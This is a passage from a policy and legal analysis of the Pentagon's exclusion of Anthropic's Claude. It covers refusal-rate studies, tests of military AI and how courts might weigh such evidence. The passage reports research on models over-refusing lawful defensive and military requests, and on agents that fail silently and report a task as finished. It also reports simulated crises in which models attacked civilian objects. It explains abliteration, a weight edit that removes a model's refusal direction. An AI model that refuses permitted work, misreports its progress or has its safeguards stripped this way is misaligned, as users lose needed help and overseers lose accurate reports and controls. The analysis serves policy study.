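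The researchers had reviewed the questions to keep out violence, so that a model would not refuse merely because of alarming words. That helps explain why the refusal rates they found were so far below EdgeRunner's. Choosing between three answers about the law is also easier than explaining a terrorist group's tactics. Some models still refused questions containing ordinary military terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Neither test used a random sample of what military users ask, so the true rate could be between the two results or outside them.

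The best sample of real requests comes from cybersecurity. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. The researchers counted vague or generic help as refusal too, and by that measure the models refused 12.2 percent of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 6.6 percent.

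The models were most likely to refuse some of the most urgent work, including 43.8 percent of requests for help with making a system harder to attack and 34.3 percent of requests to analyze malicious software. They refused no requests about reading activity logs. Users who said they had permission were refused 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for everyone else. When the researchers removed the statements about permission from those requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. The models may have treated a claim of authority as a trick, which would be a problem in a tool for soldiers.

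This study has the least favorable result for Claude, but all three models it tested date from 2024, and the requests involve defending computers, not targeting or battlefield intelligence. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, while an autonomous agent may fail silently and report that it has finished. As the Department hands more work to agents, the share of refusals with no fallback could rise even if the models refuse less often.

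Better refusal rules could reduce the problem without removing all constraints. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content. A developer would weigh how much answering would help an attacker against how much it would help a defender and how often legitimate users need such help.

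The Department's new suppliers also had constraints. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI at first offered the Department the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails. Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models. The Department evidently saw refusals as something a supplier could reduce. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that defines OpenAI's national security models as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document appeared to be a draft and that it had rejected the wording. The Department denied that the phrase is in any active contract with OpenAI.

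### What removing refusals costs

Developers can reduce refusals by altering a finished model, but this may make it less accurate. FitzGerald and colleagues tried a method called abliteration on EdgeRunner 20B, a military model based on one of OpenAI's open models. The method takes the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, which gives a direction, *r*, closely associated with refusing. It then changes the model's weights, *W*, so that they produce less activity in that direction. The full version replaces *W* with *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*, where *r* is scaled to length one.

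Before the change, EdgeRunner 20B answered only 3 percent of the veterans' questions. A moderate version of the change raised that share to 69.5 percent and lowered the model's scores on other military tasks by an average of 2 percent. A stronger version raised it to 93.1 percent but lowered the military scores by 14.3 percent, including a drop of 24 percent on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft. Even stronger versions also reduced the share of the veterans' questions that the model answered.

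Other models have shown similar losses. FitzGerald and colleagues found that an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 95.5 percent of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8 percent, but its scores on general tests fell by an average of 12.3 percent. *What does abliteration actually cost* reports that an altered version of Qwen3.5-27B scored about six or seven percentage points lower on a test of common misconceptions.

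Even a 2 percent loss in accuracy can outweigh the benefit of fewer refusals if it affects every request. Suppose EdgeRunner 20B handled the 10,000 requests in the worked example and had been right 90 percent of the time. A 2 percent drop would add 180 wrong answers, and staff would miss 18 of them. If the 200 requests that meet a constraint resembled the veterans' questions, the altered model would answer 133 more of them. If one refusal in 20 had no fallback, those extra answers would prevent about 7 failures. These assumptions are invented too, and a unit with fewer fallbacks could have fewer failures overall with the altered model.

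Abliteration is a crude method, so these figures don't show how much accuracy a model would lose if Anthropic or OpenAI retrained it more carefully. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend training a military model without any examples of refusing military requests. They expect this to avoid the loss of accuracy but have not yet shown that it does. The same experiment on Claude Gov would be more useful to the Department, because Anthropic could retrain it for the tasks that military users need and measure accuracy before and after.

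### Failures that a constraint prevents

A fair test also has to count the failures that a constraint prevents. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated international crises in which language models chose a country's military actions. All three models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian deaths as a crisis went on.

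Drinkall tested ordinary public models, not including Claude, that developers have since replaced, and did not claim to predict how a version adapted for the military would behave. Still, the results give some support to Anthropic's view that a language model should not make lethal decisions alone. They give less support to trained-in constraints, because these models had been through standard safety training and still chose civilian targets. A rule that a person must approve each strike could have stopped those attacks, if the person noticed what was wrong.

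Evidence on autonomous agents in general also favors caution. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years, despite progress in ability. They contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't establish such a rate, because it would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. Aircraft engineers also analyze how each part can fail, which is much harder with a language model.

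A direct experiment would give the same realistic tasks to two versions of one model, one with a constraint and one without it. Experienced officers would grade the results without knowing which version had produced them. They would count the tasks that the constraint blocked and the harmful mistakes that it prevented. For the ban on fully autonomous weapons, the experiment would compare a system that fires by itself with one that waits for a person to decide, in exercises with simulated weapons.

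### The Pentagon's rules for testing AI

The Department of Defense has detailed rules for testing AI. Its main manual on operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers tests of whether AI systems work in realistic military conditions. But it explicitly excludes generative AI, including large language models like Claude, until test procedures for it mature.

The manual's methods would still suit a test of refusals. Testers must measure how often a system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. They must also evaluate the consequences of errors and test the people and the AI together. They withhold some realistic test data from the developer to prevent it from training a model to pass.

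Several offices share responsibility for testing. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) provides "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations" of weapons and other systems, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing AI. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, oversees developmental testing, which happens while a system is still being developed. His office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) before the dispute began.

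CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, warns in its slides on the guidebook that testers cannot comprehensively predict an AI system's outputs and that tiny changes to an input can alter them. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, adds that technical scores may not correspond directly to performance in operations. A refusal rate is a technical score, so measuring operational failure also requires an exercise that shows how refusals affect a mission.

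The Department was also short of staff for some of this work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that government auditors found the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, the month Hegseth ordered the designation. A bipartisan Senate bill would give the Department more information about the models it uses. It would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

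Exercises are well suited to measuring fallbacks and harm. According to The Intercept (2026), the Department's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI provided for "tabletop exercises", in which staff and company experts work through a simulated situation. A tester could have Claude refuse a request halfway through one and time how long the staff took to recover.

### Which results would confirm or refute the prediction

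The Department's prediction is partly about Claude and partly about how Claude compares with other models, so no single number would decide it.

| Measurement | Result that would support the Department | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and omissions on realistic lawful tasks | Claude Gov has clearly more than the replacements | Claude Gov has as few or fewer |
| Recovery from a refusal in exercises | Units often miss the deadline | Units almost always finish in time |
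| The same model with and without the constraint | Total harm falls without it | Total harm stays the same or rises |
| Predictability | Testers cannot foresee which requests the model will refuse | Refusals fall into a few known categories |
| A less restrictive version of Claude | It still refuses too much or becomes too inaccurate | It solves the problem |

The results will probably be mixed. Claude might refuse more requests than a replacement but make fewer mistakes, or do well at intelligence analysis and badly at cyber defense. In the second case, the Department would have good grounds to stop using it for cyber defense but not necessarily for everything else. The testers should decide in advance which tasks count and how many failures are too many, so that neither side can reinterpret the results to suit itself. Officials may set that limit very low for some operations, but they should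 hold every supplier to it.

None of these measurements would resolve the concern about sabotage, because tests can miss a hidden trigger and a high refusal rate would not show that Anthropic had tampered with Claude.

### Comparing the military before and after Claude

Now that the Department has replaced Claude, it can check whether fewer tasks fail. So far officials have offered only impressions. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Michael called the change "great" and said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. Michael gave no failure rates, and neither preference nor speed measures refusals.

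Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's software, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to email, so this comparison isn't evidence about refusals either.

A simple comparison of failures before and after the change would be misleading because the replacement models are newer than the versions of Claude the military had been using, and the military's missions have changed too. The Department also moved from relying on one model to using several. Michael called the earlier reliance a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the addition of two more models to GenAI.mil in August. A user refused by one model can now try another, so failures could fall even if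 each new model refuses as often as Claude did.

The gradual changeover allows a better comparison. Michael said Maven had switched months before September, while other systems were still using Claude. The Department could compare the change in failures at units that switched early with the change over the same months at units that had not yet switched. This would control for anything that affected both groups equally, such as a busier period of the war. Separating the effect of a new model from the effect of having several models would still be difficult.

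Either comparison requires records of what users asked, what the model answered and whether the task succeeded. The Department may have some of these records. If it kept the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor, they could help show how many requests came close to a constraint. By June the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Results from those tests would be more useful if testers had given Claude Gov the same tasks.

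The cleanest comparison would give Claude Gov and each replacement the same random sample of requests that military users made to Claude, under the same conditions. The missions, users and number of available models would then be the same for every model tested. The Department would need the old requests and a working copy of Claude Gov, but it would not have to put Claude back into any military operation.

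## How a court could obtain and weigh such evidence

A judge hearing Anthropic's case could not simply order the Department to send the same requests to Claude Gov and its replacements, because judges normally look only at the administrative record. If nobody tested the model before the decision, a judge can at most count the lack of testing against the Department's explanation. Judges can, however, consider new evidence on constitutional claims.

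Test results might also be secret. A realistic test uses tasks that resemble current operations, and an enemy who learned which tasks Claude refuses could exploit that, for instance by filling radio messages with language that makes Claude refuse to translate them.

Judges disagree about how much technical evidence they can handle. In *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in gasoline, Judge David Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit called scientific review by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable. He thought courts should make agencies follow an open procedure and let the agencies decide the science. His colleague Harold Leventhal answered that Congress had given judges the job of review, so they had to learn enough to do it.

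At the May hearing in Anthropic's case, Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. According to Bloomberg Government, they suggested that Claude's unpredictability and the Department's distrust of Anthropic might be reason enough to see a risk. Judges would need a lot of help to understand why a model refuses a request, but much less to compare refusal counts, such as 12 out of 3,000 requests for one model and 30 for its replacement.

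Time is the other obstacle. The D.C. Circuit heard argument six weeks after agreeing to expedite the case, but it did not rule until 200 days after Anthropic filed its petition, longer than the Department had given itself to remove Claude. The exclusion stayed in force throughout, so the delay did not force the military to rely on a model it distrusted. But a supplier can win such a case after the customer has replaced its product, so evidence is most useful if the agency collects it before deciding or soon afterward.

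### Tools that courts already have

A court's least burdensome option is to make the agency show the supplier its evidence and consider a written reply before deciding. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls should first have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on that case when she ruled for Anthropic on the same point.

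A supplier's reply works well when the supplier knows the answer. Anthropic could explain at once that it had no access to a deployed model. It could say much less about refusals, because it cannot see what military users type. To reply usefully, it would need the Department to share the refused requests or at least describe them. The reply also helps only if the official is willing to change his mind.

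Sworn declarations can supply details that a memorandum leaves out. Judge Lin wrote that the conclusory assertions in Michael's memorandum could not, without evidence, create a factual dispute about Anthropic's access to its models. A declaration from the Department's testers would be much harder to dismiss if it gave the version of Claude, the number of requests and the share refused.

An official's sworn statement may still describe the evidence unfairly. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over the crash of a B-29 bomber that had been testing secret equipment. The Air Force swore that it could not release the accident report without harming national security, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described an engine fire and poor maintenance but did not explain how the secret equipment worked.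 A federal appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, partly because the Air Force might honestly have feared revealing details of the bomber itself.

Judges can avoid that problem by reading the secret material in private. The 2018 law that contains section 4713 provides for this, and lets the Department give classified parts of its record only to the D.C. Circuit. But a judge reading alone has nobody to point out mistakes. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, sued after the government put her on its no-fly list. Judge William Alsup read classified material in her case, but the original mistake came to light only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned under oath an FBI agent who had filled in a form the wrong way nine years earlier.

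In *Al Haramain v. Department of the Treasury*, a 2012 case about an Islamic charity, the Ninth Circuit suggested two partial remedies. The government could write an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. Law professor Shirin Sinnar described several experiments with such measures in "Procedural Experimentation and National Security in the Courts" (2018). These measures would be easier than usual in Anthropic's case because the Pentagon had already cleared the company to work with Top Secret information.

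Courts can also admit outside evidence to explain a technology, as Judge Lin did with Ramasamy's declaration. She cited *San Luis & Delta-Mendota Water Authority v. Locke* (2014), which allows judges to use such evidence to understand a technical subject, but not to decide whether the agency made the right choice. An engineer could therefore explain why a deployed model does not change. A refusal test that Anthropic ran after the designation would probably be inadmissible on the same claim, because its purpose would be to show that the Department was wrong.

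A judge who distrusts both sides' experts can appoint a neutral one, but even with neutral advice, a judge can end up redoing an agency's scientific work. In a related case about the delta smelt, a small fish, the Ninth Circuit allowed the trial judge to use experts he had appointed, but ruled that he should not have relied on the many declarations from the parties' experts. It largely reversed his decision against the wildlife agency.

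An appointed expert can also work with military secrets. In the 1980s *The Washington Post* sued for records of the failed 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. The trial judge decided to appoint a special master, an outsider empowered to assist the court, to draw a representative sample from thousands of classified pages. The D.C. Circuit declined to block the appointment in 1988.

A cleared expert could measure refusals the same way, by taking a random sample of military requests from the Department's logs and reporting how many Claude Gov had refused. Finding an independent expert might be difficult, because many people who know these models well have worked for a supplier or for the Department. A challenge under section 4713 also goes straight to an appeals court, and appeals courts can appoint special masters but rarely do.

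Sometimes a court need only ask a pointed question. Lawfare reported that Judge Lin gave the lawyers five written questions before the summer hearing. She or the D.C. Circuit could have asked how many lawful requests Claude Gov had refused and whether anyone had counted. A lawyer's answer is not evidence, but an admission that nobody had counted would be informative.

Finally, a court can send a decision back for better reasons and either cancel it or leave it in force in the meantime. Leaving it in force protects the military if the prediction is right, but removes the pressure to finish reconsidering it. In July 2010 the D.C. Circuit told the State Department to reconsider its listing of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, as a terrorist organization, because the group had not had a chance to answer the unclassified evidence. The court left the listing in place,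 and almost two years later the State Department still had not decided. The court then set a four-month deadline, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton removed the group from the list in September 2012.

Judge Lin distinguished that line of cases because the errors in them were only procedural, whereas she thought the Department had also misapplied section 3252. In a dispute about refusals, a court could leave an exclusion in force for 90 days and cancel it if the Department had not produced test results by then. That would give testers time to collect realistic requests without making the exclusion permanent based on an untested prediction.

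### A graded standard of deference

Even with these tools for obtaining evidence, a judge must still decide how much of the Department's prediction to accept without evidence. The judge could apply a graded standard, which would divide the prediction into parts and set a level of deference for each. For example, the judge might defer heavily on how much a failure would matter in combat, but much less on how often the software fails.

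| Question | Deference | What the Department would put in the record |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm would a refusal do? | High | A reasoned statement from officers who run such operations |
| How often does the model refuse? | Low, once there has been time to test | Results for Claude Gov and its replacement, or a reason why nobody can test them |
| Can the unit recover in time? | Moderate | Results from exercises, or commanders' experience |
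| How much risk is acceptable? | High | A limit that applies to every supplier |

Under this standard, the Department might well have kept its exclusion in the spring of 2026 but had more difficulty defending it by the summer. In March it was fighting a war, and a court could have accepted its officials' estimate for a few months. When Hegseth refused to reconsider in June, the Department was testing models from three other companies, so a judge could reasonably have asked for Claude Gov's results on the same tasks.

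The standard would sometimes favor the military. In the Navy's sonar case, a judge applying it would have accepted the admirals' account of the harm from losing an exercise, but asked for the exercise reports to learn when crews had shut down the sonar. If those reports had confirmed that crews did so only at unimportant moments, the Navy would have won with a stronger record.

Existing law supports part of this approach. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court let regulators assume that swearing on television harms children, because nobody could run a controlled study to prove it. Justice Antonin Scalia contrasted this with a "failure to adduce empirical data that can readily be obtained". Refusal rates seem to be readily obtainable, at least for common tasks.

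But in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court held that agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies. A judge could therefore ask why the Department had ignored data it could easily obtain, but probably could not require a test in every case. Congress would have to impose that requirement.

Jonathan Masur proposed in "A Hard Look or a Blind Eye" (2005) that courts examine the military's factual claims as rigorously as those of other agencies. Chesney's test, which depends on who is more likely to be right about a particular fact, also favors considering the questions separately.

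Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges should defer heavily during emergencies, because the executive knows more and court review slows it down. Their argument is persuasive for the first weeks of a crisis but weaker once the executive has had months to collect evidence it controls.

*Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the former judges who supported Anthropic objected to courts deferring merely because the executive invokes national security. A judge could agree with them and still reject a graded standard, for example by preferring one moderate level of deference for every question.

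### Objections to grading deference

Military officials could object that judges would end up second-guessing commanders, because how often a model refuses is hard to separate from how much harm its refusals cause. Ten refusals during routine paperwork matter less than one during an ambush. Choosing which requests to include in the test also requires military knowledge.

The Department could choose the requests itself, provided it did so before seeing the results and used the same ones for every supplier. It could also give more weight to urgent tasks. A judge would then check whether the Department had followed its own plan, without making military decisions. Officials who already wanted to exclude a supplier could still choose tasks that its model was known to refuse, but independent testers would reduce that risk.

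Secrecy is a more practical problem. An enemy might learn from the refusal rate alone how much a unit can rely on its software, and each additional lawyer or expert who sees the details increases the chance of a leak. Filing the evidence privately reduces the risk but does not remove it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, argued in "Secret Reason-Giving" (2020) that officials can make better decisions when they have to give reasons, even if the reasons stay secret. On that view, preparing a classified test report could improve the Department's decision even before a judge reads it.

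The hardest objection to answer is that sampling cannot measure the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose officers testify that one refusal during a missile attack could sink a ship, so they can accept no more than one refusal per million requests. Testers would need about three million requests without a refusal to show with 95 percent confidence that the model meets that limit. A test of 3,000 requests without a refusal would do little to address the officers' concern.

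But testing the replacement model would have the same limits, so they are no reason to single out Claude. The Department would still need evidence that Claude is worse than the replacement, such as more refusals on similar but less urgent tasks, or a known constraint that applies to missile defense.

Officials can also analyze a risk that they cannot quantify. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), nuclear regulators argued that there was no point in studying the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a planned storage site for spent fuel, because they could not quantify the risk of an attack. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because the regulators could describe the risk without numbers. Another appeals court later disagreed with the Ninth Circuit about whether environmental law covers terrorism at all. Similarly, engineers could vary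 the details of a missile warning given to Claude, look for refusals, and explain which constraint caused any they found.

Thayer would give more weight to the uncertainty, since a commander has to plan around it. A graded standard gives it that weight for a limited time, after which an agency that could have run a test and didn't would receive less deference. Without such a limit, officials have little reason to look for results that might contradict their claims.

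### What Congress requires

Neither statute requires the Department to test a product before excluding its supplier. Under section 4713, an agency's acquisition and information officers must jointly recommend the exclusion after reviewing any risk assessment available to them. The supplier normally gets 30 days to respond, and the agency must explain the basis for the recommendation as far as national security allows. An official could meet these requirements with a memorandum that contained no measurements.

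The annual defense authorization bill is an obvious place to change these rules, since Congress created what became section 3252 in the one for 2011. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unclear whether either version addresses the evidence needed for a designation. A reporting requirement like the one in the separate Senate bill on AI contractors would not by itself make the Department rely on what it learned.

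An amendment could require test results for a product and its likely replacement whenever an agency excludes the product because of how it behaves. An exclusion based on espionage would not need them. Urgent cases would need an exception, preferably with a fixed end date instead of the "as soon as practicable" standard that section 4713 now uses for delayed notice.
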